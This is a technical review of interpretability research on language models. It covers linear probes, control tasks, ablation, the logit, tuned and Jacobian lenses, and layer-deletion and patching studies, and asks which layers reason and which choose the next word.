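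A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, even if the model doesn't represent the answer. Hidden states contain several thousand numbers, so even a linear probe may learn which label goes with which word, then do well on new sentences that contain the same words. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give every word a random label and train a second probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the model shouldn't represent them, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on this control task, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is more informative than accuracy alone.

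Control tasks do not rule out that a probe relies on cues in the wording of a particular prompt. Researchers often check for this by training a classifier on the text alone. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses a neater test on prompts that assign an obligation to each of several entities and then ask about one of them. It keeps the assignments fixed and changes only the entity in the question. With $K$ entities, a probe that only detects which obligations appear, or which came last, is right $1/K$ of the time. The actual probes were more accurate than that in 15 of 16 models, by about 0.37 on average.

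Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) combine probing with ablation in *Amnesic Probing*, to test whether the model uses what the probe reads. They train a linear probe and then delete the direction it relies on:

$$h'=h-\frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w$$

Elazar and colleagues delete from the hidden states the directions a probe uses. They repeat this with new probes until a new one can do no better than guess, then let the model continue from the edited vectors. If its predictions worsen more than they do when equally many random directions are removed, the model was using something in the deleted directions. They found that a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the deletion worsened the model's predictions.

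A review, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), concludes that a probe alone gives an upper bound on the information that a model could use. Even this may overstate what a probe can show, because the bound holds only for information in a form that the chosen probe can read. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, vectors steered the output although a two-layer probe and two other decoding methods all failed to read the answer.

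### Validity in a model that always answers yes

The most striking probe results come from models that answer badly. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and told it to answer YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added negation or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

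Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on a language model's hidden states to separate valid from invalid conclusions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.964. They used 30 logical structures, each in 20 topics. Each time, they tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data and chose the layer without looking at that structure. A baseline that measures word overlap reached 0.759, and a separate text encoder reached 0.642. The probe still scored 0.897 on 73 invalid conclusions that had essentially the same words as the valid ones in a different order. It performed close to chance through layer 4 and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16, so the signal was not simply present in the input.

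This looks like a model that reasons correctly somewhere inside while a separate output mechanism ignores the result. Villuri and colleagues tested that reading by comparing the probe with the margin between the two answer logits:

$$m=u^\top h_L$$

where $h_L$ is the final vector and $u$ is the difference between the unembedding vectors for YES and NO. The margin is also a linear readout of a hidden state, except that its weights come from the language model's own training. It ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The model answered YES to everything because all the margins were positive, on average 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would flip. When Villuri and colleagues moved that threshold, using a value fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

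So most of what the probe found was already present in the next-token scores. In the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the difference is very small (0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the margin). Across 90 combinations of prompt and model, drawn from five models in three families, accuracy tended to be lower when the margins were further from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93). These results do not support the idea that the model holds a verdict separate from its next-token predictions.

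A maze task gave the probe a somewhat larger advantage. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid and proposes a final position. For paths of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so the hidden states held some information about the right answer that did not reach the output. For longer paths they scored 0.58 and 0.54, which suggests the model had hardly worked out the answer.

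*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar tendency to answer "yes" in the larger Qwen3.5-9B. A probe could read the correct answer almost perfectly on short chains of relations. On reworded versions of the problems, AUROC at layer 26 fell from 0.98 at length 16 to 0.75 at length 64 and 0.54 at length 256. The simplest explanation is that the model no longer computes the answer in a single pass for the longest chains, although the answer may still be present in a form that a linear probe misses.

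### Probes on written chains of thought

Models can avoid that limit by writing out their intermediate steps as a chain of thought, so that each step becomes part of the input for the next. This gives researchers many more hidden states to label, but it also puts much of the reasoning into the text, so a probe may pick it up from the words.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) divides solutions to mathematical problems into eight operations, including extracting a fact from the question, splitting a problem into parts, recalling a formula, deduction, algebra and arithmetic. GPT-5 assigned the labels and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sample passages, so the labels are usable but noisy.

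The probes distinguished the operations in all three models that Jeong and colleagues tested, and did so best in the middle layers. In Qwen3-8B the average AUROC was 0.937 on unseen passages, compared with 0.849 for a classifier given only the words and 0.718 for one given only the passage's position in the solution. Much of the score can therefore be achieved using only the surface of the text. The rest probably comes from context, because the same token had different vectors in different kinds of passage, and these differences emerged in the middle layers. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, its vector moved away from the direction for the passage's operation.

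The masking experiment traces where the information comes from, but it does not test whether the model uses the operation directions to get the right answer. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the probes identified the operation nearly as well in passages that contained a factual error, such as a wrong sum, as in passages without one (0.955 against 0.971). The probes seem to detect what kind of passage the model is writing, whether or not the inference is correct. This information is useful for predicting the next token, since an arithmetic passage will probably continue with digits and an extraction with words from the question.

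Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, probed for progress through a solution instead. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps, recorded the vector at the token just before each "Step" marker, and trained a probe to recognise each step number. The probe for step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer. For step 5, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at layer 0, depending on the version of the model, and passed 90% only after layer 6. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 59% accuracy.

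Sun and colleagues describe the regions that these vectors occupy as step-specific subspaces. They found them in the base model, which had only been pretrained, so next-token training on ordinary text was enough to produce these subspaces, whatever their function. Probes trained on the base model scored 97% or better on the instruction-tuned version and 90% or better on a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The extra training mainly made it possible to tell at earlier layers that the final answer was coming.

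The hidden state just before "Step 4" may encode "4" only because the model is about to write that number. Sun and colleagues partly address this by applying the same probes to solutions written without a prescribed format, where accuracy was still between 83% and 93%. Counting steps is useful in many formats, though, and later steps have more text before them, which the probes could be detecting. The probes show that the model keeps track of its progress, but not that it carries out step 4 in one subspace and step 5 in another.

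Comparing correct and incorrect solutions reveals more about the reasoning itself. Between the first and second steps, final-layer vectors moved about equally far in both groups (170.1 and 169.8 units). Between the last step and the answer marker, they moved 115.0 units in correct solutions and 101.6 in incorrect ones. A classifier could use these late movements to predict whether the coming answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.85 averaged over three runs. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, and features derived from the model's provisional next-token scores gave 0.77. Early steps were of little help in predicting correctness.

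By the last step, however, the model has written nearly the whole solution, and the vectors may reflect a mistake already in the text. The signal also depends heavily on the task and format. A classifier trained on GSM8K scored 0.73 on harder mathematics, 0.64 on general-knowledge questions, and only 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model chose its own format. The step probes transferred much better, so the hidden states seem to encode progress more consistently across tasks than they encode errors.

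### Logical form as movement

Both studies label single points in a solution. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Geometry of Reasoning* that logical form shows up in the movement from one point to the next, while topic and language determine where the points are. They built 30 logical skeletons of 8 to 16 steps and had GPT-5 write out each one on 20 topics and in four languages. Villuri and colleagues took their premises from this collection. For each step $t$, Zhou, Wang and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors of its tokens to get a point $y_t$. They then compared the texts by position $y_t$, "velocity" $y_t-y_{t-1}$, and curvature, which is $1/R$ for the circle of radius $R$ through three points.

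The values for Qwen3-0.6B are average similarities between texts that share a logical skeleton, a topic or a language. The last row is for texts with their sentences in random order.

| Quantity compared | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Curvature, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

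The position of the hidden states depends mostly on the text's language, but texts with the same logic have the most similar velocity and curvature. The pattern was much the same in five other models, up to LLaMA3 8B. Zhou and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction can lead a model to internalise logic as a property separate from surface meaning.

The data support a weaker conclusion. A velocity similarity of 0.17 is small, though larger than the others. Shared vocabulary can hardly explain a match between Japanese and German, but texts built from the same skeleton may also have sentences of similar length and type at each step, such as a long conditional at step 3 and a short conclusion at step 4. Shuffling would destroy that alignment too, so comparison with the shuffled baseline cannot separate the effect of logical structure from that of a common sentence arrangement. The models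 also only read these texts, and Zhou and colleagues say that their measures have no established connection to whether a model answers correctly. The curvature could therefore reflect how the text is built and play no part in drawing a conclusion.

### A transformer that extracts digits

It is hard to settle such doubts for ordinary text, because no one can list in advance the intermediate results that the model ought to need. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task for which a formula supplies the list. Their model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and has to give that digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

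$$y=\left\lfloor\frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod $B$" means the remainder after division by $B$. For example, if $N=500$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, dividing $N$ by $B^D=16$ gives 31.25, which rounds down to 31. Dividing 31 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15. This matches the expansion $500=1\cdot 256+15\cdot 16+4$, where 15 is the coefficient of 16.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models got 99.83% of answers exactly right on combinations of number and base not in the training data.

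Linear probes then recovered every stage of the formula. At the position of $D$ in the prompt, which comes after $N$ and $B$, the probe for $B^D$ had an $R^2$ of 1.00 at layer 0. The probes for the quotient and the rounded quotient both reached 0.96 at layer 2. The probe for the answer did best at the output, reaching 0.94 at layer 9. A natural interpretation is that the model computes the power, then the quotient, and passes it to the output positions for the final remainder.

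A baseline regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ did much worse than the probes, with an $R^2$ of 0.50 for the quotient, so simple correlation with the input does not explain the probes' accuracy. But probes on untrained networks with random weights recovered some of the intermediate quantities nearly as well as probes on the trained ones. For the quotient, training closed at most a third of the gap between the random network's score and a perfect one. Even with random weights, attention and feed-forward layers mix their inputs in so many ways that a linear probe can combine the results into a good estimate of a quantity the network never learned to compute.

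Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the position of $D$ to find out what the outputs take from it. Blocking it in every layer cut accuracy to 32%. Blocking it only from layer 4 onwards changed almost nothing, and blocking it from layer 2 onwards left accuracy at 91%. The outputs therefore rely mostly on information they take from that position in very early layers. That information could still include the quotient, which a probe can also read from early layers.

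Patching does rule out that the output positions use the quotient. Darade and Thorat ran the model on a second prompt and substituted that prompt's information wherever the output positions attended to the position of $D$. Suppose the second prompt has $N=700$ instead of 500, which gives a rounded quotient of 43 and an answer of 11. If the output positions used the quotient, patching should change the model's answer from 15 to 11. Patching from prompts that differed only in $N$ never changed the answer. Neither did patching from prompts that differed only in $B$, which rules out the power $B^D$ as well. When only $D$ differed, the model gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The vector at that position contains the power and the quotient, but the output positions take only the value of $D$ from it.

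A search for the attention routes that the model needs gave consistent results. A fifth of the candidate connections were enough for 93% accuracy, and in these reduced networks $N$, $B$ and $D$ travelled to the output mostly by separate routes. The model combines them there, but Darade and Thorat did not analyze how. It may still compute a quotient at the output, so they claim only that the model does not pass on the quantities that the probes found earlier.

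This result shows that all the usual evidence from a probing study, including a near-perfect score, a sensible order of layers and a baseline on the raw input, can point to an algorithm whose intermediate results the model does not pass on. Because the result comes from a small network trained on a single task, it does not show that probes usually mislead in language models.

### What a probe can locate

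Similar mismatches occur in pretrained models. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) uses a task in which Qwen3-8B must report the current state of something after a series of events. The experiment took pairs of prompts with different answers and patched the model along one direction at a time. Patching along the direction joining the average vectors of the two cases had nearly as much effect as patching the whole vector. The direction from which a classifier could best decode the state had a much smaller effect. The model did use the information, but the best probe missed the direction with the larger effect. A logistic regression is fitted to separate the labels, so it can pick up a faint but reliable by-product of the variable that the later layers read.

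*Lagged Coupling* (2026) tracks the same gap through training in Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At every size, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. The variable became readable from the model's output scores only gradually, and later in the larger models. A probe may find the wrong direction, so the null results do not prove that the models weren't using the variable. Still, a steep rise in probe accuracy is weak evidence of when a model starts to use what it represents.

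A probe identifies the layers and positions where information is available in a simple form. In the test of logical validity, the rise in the probe's score from chance to 0.95 between layers 4 and 16 is good evidence that those layers make validity easier to read, but it doesn't identify which heads or MLPs are responsible. A high score at layer 20 doesn't show that layer 20 contributes anything, because the residual stream carries forward whatever earlier layers have added. Patching can point to different layers and positions. In *Computation, Not Memory*, patching had the largest effect at the token that stated the fact up to layer 14, at the question tokens from layer 16 to 22, and at the final token after that.

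A probe alone cannot separate reasoning from next-token prediction. A probe trained on validity labels finds a direction in the hidden states that correlates with validity, but the same direction could also help the model choose between "therefore" and "however" in an essay, and the probe's accuracy would not reveal this. Testing for it would require removing the direction and measuring how much the model's performance drops on both logic problems and ordinary text. Reasoning and prediction are even harder to tell apart near the output, because the model itself uses a linear readout to turn its final vector into an answer. A probe for the correct answer there may be detecting a conclusion the model has reached or only the word it is about to write.

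## Which layers reason and which layers choose the next word

Researchers can apply a model's unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer to get the next word the model would predict if it stopped there. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labels or extra training. Repeating it at every layer shows at what depth the prediction settles. Experiments that skip or edit layers can then test whether the layers that reasoning depends on come before that point.

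### Predictions read from intermediate layers

This technique, the logit lens, dates from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. For layer $\ell$ it computes

$$p_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U^\top\,\operatorname{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after that layer, $\operatorname{Norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. At the last layer, $p_\ell$ is the model's actual prediction.

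*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) applied the lens to GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one. The divergence fell very little in the first half of the network, then much faster from about the midpoint. In some Pythia models, the predictions became less certain again in the last few layers.

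The slow start has two possible explanations. The early layers may not have begun to form a prediction, or they may hold one in directions that the unembedding does not read, like the third coordinate of the vector (2, 1, 5) in the earlier example. The tuned lens, which Belrose, Furman and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows for the second possibility by learning a correction for each layer:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U^\top\,\operatorname{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

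Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring $p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

This training target can also make the tuned lens give the final answer too early. In the example, the logit lens reads (2, 1, 5) as "Bob", but a later MLP adds part of the third coordinate to the second, which changes the prediction to "the". Trained on enough such cases, the tuned lens will learn an $A_\ell$ that does the same addition, and it will give "the" before the MLP has run. It would do so even if the third coordinate had no effect on the output and merely tended to be large in texts where "the" comes next. The lens therefore shows how well a linear map can forecast the final prediction from a given layer. Even if it gives the right answer to a logic problem at layer 12, the model may still not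 have made the inference by that layer. The logit lens, by contrast, can miss an answer that the model already holds in another form.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined their lens results with a cruder experiment. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and compared the model's predictions before and after on a million tokens of ordinary text. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so some of what neighbouring layers do probably doesn't depend on their order.

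They proposed from these results that models process text in four overlapping stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build features of the text without getting much closer to predicting the next word. From about halfway through the model, many components together turn those features into candidate words. The last layers remove information that is no longer needed and adjust the model's confidence.

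The evidence for the last two stages is the most direct. The output weights of some MLP neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, while those of others strongly lower them. The score-raising neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through the layers, after which the score-lowering ones outnumber them. No single neuron seems to determine the next token. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from such neurons whether the next token would be "ing". Probes using groups of neurons did better than those using any single neuron, and some did better than the model itself.

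Their evidence for the second stage, where intermediate results should appear, comes mainly from other researchers' probing and patching. They also averaged their results over all kinds of token, and none of their tests required the model to draw an inference. The four stages therefore describe how models continue ordinary text. Later work keeps the broad division between layers that build features and layers that form a prediction, and examines whether either group matters more for reasoning than for other tasks.

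### The layers that mathematics depends on

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, used the same kind of deletion on mathematics. They set all the attention and MLP weights of one layer to zero, so that the residual stream passed through it unchanged, and had the model write out solutions to problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH500. For most layers the loss was modest. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy collapsed when they removed layer 23, and in Llama-3.1-8B when they removed layer 15 or 18. Removing these critical layers cut accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the worst layer cost only 10–30%. (In both models, removing one of the first layers made the text incoherent.)

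Some of this contrast may arise because mathematical solutions take more steps than factual answers, not because only mathematics depends on particular layers. If removing a layer spoils one step in twenty, a one-step answer is still right 95% of the time, but a ten-step solution is right only about 60% of the time. The difference in length does not explain why layer 23 matters more than layer 22, but it weakens the comparison with TriviaQA. A fairer test would compare the damage per token, as Lad and colleagues did for ordinary text.

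It is also unclear whether the critical layers do the reasoning or only the arithmetic. Nepal and colleagues print two answers to the question of how long someone who reads 8 pages in 20 minutes needs to read 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen still writes fluently and sets the problem up correctly at 0.4 pages per minute, but then gives 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also has the right plan but gives 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5. Two examples are weak evidence, but both are consistent with these layers supporting arithmetic and the plan coming from elsewhere. In Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP caused nearly all the damage, whereas in its layer 15 and in Qwen's layer 23, attention and the MLP both contributed.

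Nepal and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions of each model trained by instruction tuning, by training on a stronger model's written reasoning, and by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The same layers were critical in every version and at every level of difficulty, so next-token pretraining had evidently already made them important. However, deleting a whole layer is too coarse a test to show whether later training changed what happens inside it.

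Li, Li and Zhou (2026) reached a similar result in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. To locate vision, they replaced the vectors of one image with those of another at a chosen layer and checked whether the answer changed. Recognising objects depended mostly on early layers, while reading text and counting also depended on middle layers. To locate reasoning, they skipped layers while the model worked on text-only mathematics. Errors rose most when the skipped layers were in the last third of the network, layers 19 to 27. They capped answers at 128 tokens, which is short for a worked solution, so some of these errors may come from answers that were cut off.

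Li and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning with one third of its layers frozen. On text-only reasoning, the model scored 26 before this training, 34 after training with no layers frozen, 34 with the last third frozen, and 38 with the middle third frozen. These scores don't support their conclusion that the gains depend on the later layers. Training can apparently make a model better at solving problems by changing layers other than the ones it needs to solve them.

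### What else a skipped layer breaks

All these deletions share a difficulty that comes from the residual stream. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be what layer $\ell$ adds to the stream. Skipping layer $s$ removes $\Delta_s$ from the final vector, but every later layer also receives a different input and adds something different. The total change in the final vector of a model with $L$ layers is

$$\tilde h_L-h_L=-\Delta_s+\sum_{\ell>s}\big(\tilde\Delta_\ell-\Delta_\ell\big)$$

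where the tilde marks values after the deletion. The first term is the layer's own contribution to the output. The second is everything that goes differently downstream, and it can be much the larger of the two. It includes cases where a later layer needed a partial result from layer $s$, which is what researchers want to find. But it also includes cases where a later layer simply malfunctions because training never exposed it to such an input. It can even include repairs, where later components make up for the loss and so hide the layer's importance.

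Layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B has only four layers after it, so malfunction in later layers is a less likely explanation there than it would be for layer 3. The problem is more serious for layers in the middle of a network.

One control is to remove the layer's contribution from a single later layer's input. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, first run the model normally, then subtract $\Delta_s$ from the input of one later layer and recompute only that layer. Any change must come from that layer's own use of $\Delta_s$, because everything in between has run as usual. They express it as a share of the layer's normal output:

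$$D(s,\ell)=\frac{\lVert\tilde\Delta_\ell-\Delta_\ell\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert}$$

In another version, they skip a layer only while the model reads the prompt and restore it while the model writes. Changes during writing then result from the loss of information that the layer would have stored earlier. Neither control keeps the vectors within their normal range, because the later layer still receives an input without the skipped layer's contribution. Replacing that contribution with its average, or with the contribution from another prompt, keeps the vectors closer to that range. Li and colleagues' image swap works this way, but their test of reasoning doesn't, because there is no separate set of reasoning tokens to exchange.

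### Abstract rules in the middle layers

Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B and four other models, interfering with middle layers disturbed later layers more than interfering with the first or last layers did. They argue that abstract reasoning forms mainly in the middle layers. They chose the components to test by a statistical criterion that doesn't involve the answer.

The criterion starts from the size of each attention head's output at every token the model writes. For each pair of heads, Zhang and colleagues ask how well the two current sizes predict the two sizes at the next token, and they split this information into parts. Some of it is redundant, in that either head would supply it alone, as either of two thermometers gives the temperature of a room. Some is synergistic and needs both, as one has to see two coins to know whether they match. Their score for head $i$ is

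$$S_i=C_i-P_i$$

where $C_i$ is the synergistic information that remains synergistic at the next token, averaged over the head's pairings with all other heads, and $P_i$ is the redundant information that remains redundant. Heads with high scores, which they call composition-oriented, were concentrated in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B as it solved GSM8K problems. Heads with low scores, which they associate with preserving information, were more common at both ends.

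The score measures less than its name implies. The size of a head's output shows how much the head adds to the stream but not what it adds, so two heads can have a high score without combining any facts. Zhang and colleagues also computed the scores from only ten problems.

They therefore looked separately at what the middle layers represent. While the model solved GSM8K problems, its hidden states varied in fewer independent ways in the middle layers than elsewhere. (Kean and Boix-Adsera measured a different quantity, the rank of the subspace that a logic task needs, and found that it falls with depth.) They then gave the model word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same ABBA rule in two vocabularies with no shared words. The two vocabularies produced more similar arrangements of hidden states in the middle layers. A probe trained on what a layer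 adds to the stream for one vocabulary could also identify the rule in the other, and it too did best in the middle layers. The last visible word became harder to identify from those additions.

The probe gives better evidence because its patterns all had four words. The comparison of hidden states mixed patterns of three and four words, so pattern length could account for some of the similarity. But the probe prompts also stopped one word before the end of a pattern. After two full examples of ABBA and then "cat dog dog", the missing word is "cat", whereas under the rule ABBB it would be "dog". Knowing the rule is therefore the same as knowing which earlier word to repeat. The middle layers encode the rule abstractly, in a form that doesn't depend on the vocabulary, but the rule is also what the model needs to predict the next token.

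Finally, Zhang and colleagues removed heads and measured accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the highest-scoring heads first, moderately when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the lowest-scoring heads first. The order was broadly the same in all five models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. So the score identifies heads that matter for solving these problems. But the random heads came from all layers except the first and last, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a high score from the effect of being in the middle layers. Choosing random heads from the same layers as the high-scoring ones would have separated the two. They also didn't test the damaged models on ordinary text, where performance might have fallen just as much.

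### The predicted word in the late layers

If middle layers work out a rule, later layers still have to turn it into a word. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, looked for the depth at which this happens in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the models calendar questions, such as which month comes three months after April. Twelve months and twelve intervals made 144 prompts, and the models answered between 70% and 95% of them correctly.

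They tried to change the answer in two ways. First, they edited the vector at the word "April". To push it towards "June", they averaged each word's vectors over all prompts that contained it and added the difference between the two averages. If the model used the edited month, its answer should move from July towards September. Second, they edited the vector at the final position, from which the model produces its answer. This time they grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted before averaging, so the difference between two averages represented the answer, regardless of the inputs.

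Editing the input month worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and editing the answer worked in roughly the last third. The switch came at about the same depth in all three models. Editing the interval followed the same pattern as editing the month.

Haim and McNamee describe this as a move from processing context to forming a prediction, but the experiment shows something more specific. Once attention heads have copied "April" to the final position, editing the original word no longer has any effect, whether or not the model has done the addition. The first edit therefore shows when the model stops using that word, and the second shows when the final position holds an answer that later layers will keep. The addition must happen around or before this point, but the edits don't show which layer performs it.

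They also asked which property of the late vectors carries the answer. A vector has a direction and a length, or norm, and the final readout treats the two differently:

$$p=\operatorname{softmax}\big(\lVert h_L\rVert\;W_U^\top\hat h_L\big)$$

where $\hat h_L$ is the final vector scaled to length 1. The direction fixes the order of the words, while the length only makes the distribution sharper or flatter. (Models of this kind rescale the vector just before the readout as well, so the length of the last vector matters even less than the formula implies.) As this predicts, changing only the direction at the final position still changed the answer in the late layers, and changing only the length had no effect at any depth. The control is selective in this sense. Haim and McNamee scored the edits by how far they shifted the model's preference between two months, which leaves open what else the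 edits altered.

The pattern appears in ordinary sentences from Wikipedia as well as in calendar sums. The angle between the vectors of two different words began to track the difference between the model's predictions only in the late phase. When the vectors all belonged to full stops, though, the relationship grew gradually from layer to layer. How sharp the transition looks therefore depends partly on which vectors one compares.

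### Middle or late

The studies appear to disagree about where reasoning takes place.

| Study | Model | Test | Layers that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Skip a layer, score mathematics | 15 and 18 |
| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | Skip a layer, score mathematics | 23 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 28 layers | Skip a layer, score mathematics | Mostly 19 to 27 |
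| Zhang and colleagues | Five models, 4 to 14 billion parameters | Score and remove heads, disturb later layers | Middle, varying by model |
| Haim and McNamee | Three models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Edit the answer at the final position | Roughly the last third |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Using the same method and problems, Nepal and colleagues found critical layers just past the midpoint of Llama but more than four fifths of the way through Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model with the same number of layers, and their late third includes layer 23, so the two studies may well have found the same thing. Zhang and colleagues studied Qwen3, Gemma and the same Llama model in which Nepal and colleagues also found the critical layers in the middle.

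The task explains little of the disagreement, since Zhang et al., Nepal et al. and Li et al. all used GSM8K. Their definitions of the middle layers explain more. Li et al. divide the network into equal thirds. Zhang et al. set no fixed boundary, and the region they identify starts early in the smallest Qwen3 model, spreads widely in the largest, and alternates with other layers in Llama. They count all of these patterns as support because the region lies away from the outermost layers, but layer 23 of 28 would also qualify as the middle by that standard.

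The interventions also differ in what they measure. Li and Nepal and their colleagues measure wrong answers, to which any layer can contribute. Zhang and colleagues' layer tests measure how much a layer affects the layers after it, so a layer near the end has little chance of scoring high. A layer that finishes a calculation and passes the result straight to the output would look critical on the first measure but score very low on the second.

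The late transition doesn't conflict with any of this, since Haim and McNamee were looking for the predicted word, not the reasoning. But their result, combined with that of Nepal and colleagues, makes it harder to separate the two by depth. In Llama, the critical layers for mathematics come before the last third of the network, as one would expect if the model reasoned first and chose a word afterwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics depends most on layer 23, which is well inside the last third, where editing the final position already controls the answer. That layer is therefore among those that form the next-token prediction.

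This overlap is less surprising in a written solution. When a model writes "120/0.4 =", the next token is the result of the division, so a late layer that improves the choice of digit also improves the arithmetic. Calendar questions, which the model answers in one pass, would better separate reasoning from choosing the next word, but Nepal and colleagues did not skip layers on such a task.

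## The Jacobian lens and the concepts a model holds but does not say

One way to separate reasoning from the choice of the next word would be to read out words that the model is using but is not about to write. The logit lens reads only the next word, and the tuned lens can give the final answer before the model has worked it out. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a lens that also takes later words into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, apply it to three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They look for unstated intermediate concepts and then exchange them for others to see whether the answer changes. (The title borrows a term from neuroscience for a shared store that many processes in the brain can read.)

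### From causal effects to a list of words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what would happen to the output if the vector at one layer and position changed slightly. The change would alter the final vector at that position and at every later one. For small changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say something with whatever that prompt happens to require. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general disposition, so they average:

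$$J_\ell=\Big\langle \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\Big\rangle_{t'\ge t}$$

where $h_\ell(t)$ is the vector that changes, at position $t$, $h_L(t')$ is the final vector at the position $t'$ where they measure the effect, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text like that used in pretraining. This gives one square matrix per layer. The readout has the same form as the logit lens, with the matrix inserted:

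$$p_\ell^{J}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U^\top\operatorname{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The lens produces a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. Each token $w$ has a direction at each layer $\ell$, the J-lens vector $v_w=J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's column in the unembedding matrix. Apart from rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the hidden state.

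In the three-coordinate example, the vector was (2, 1, 5), and a later MLP added 0.4 times the third coordinate to the score for "the". If the MLP does this in every context, and the vector has no effect on later positions, the J-lens vector for "the" is (0, 1, 0.4). "The" then scores 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3, against 2 for "Bob". If the MLP does this in only one context out of ten, the average weight is 0.04 and "the" scores 1.2, so "Bob" scores higher even on a prompt where the model is about to write "the". The J-lens lists the words that a vector would, on average over many contexts, make the model more likely to write now or later, rather than forecasting the next word. Unlike the tuned lens, it gives weight only to coordinates that change the output.

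The three lenses give different results on a question that requires the model to identify Mars and answer "red". The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments below about 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% onward. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered the concepts most reliably and was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

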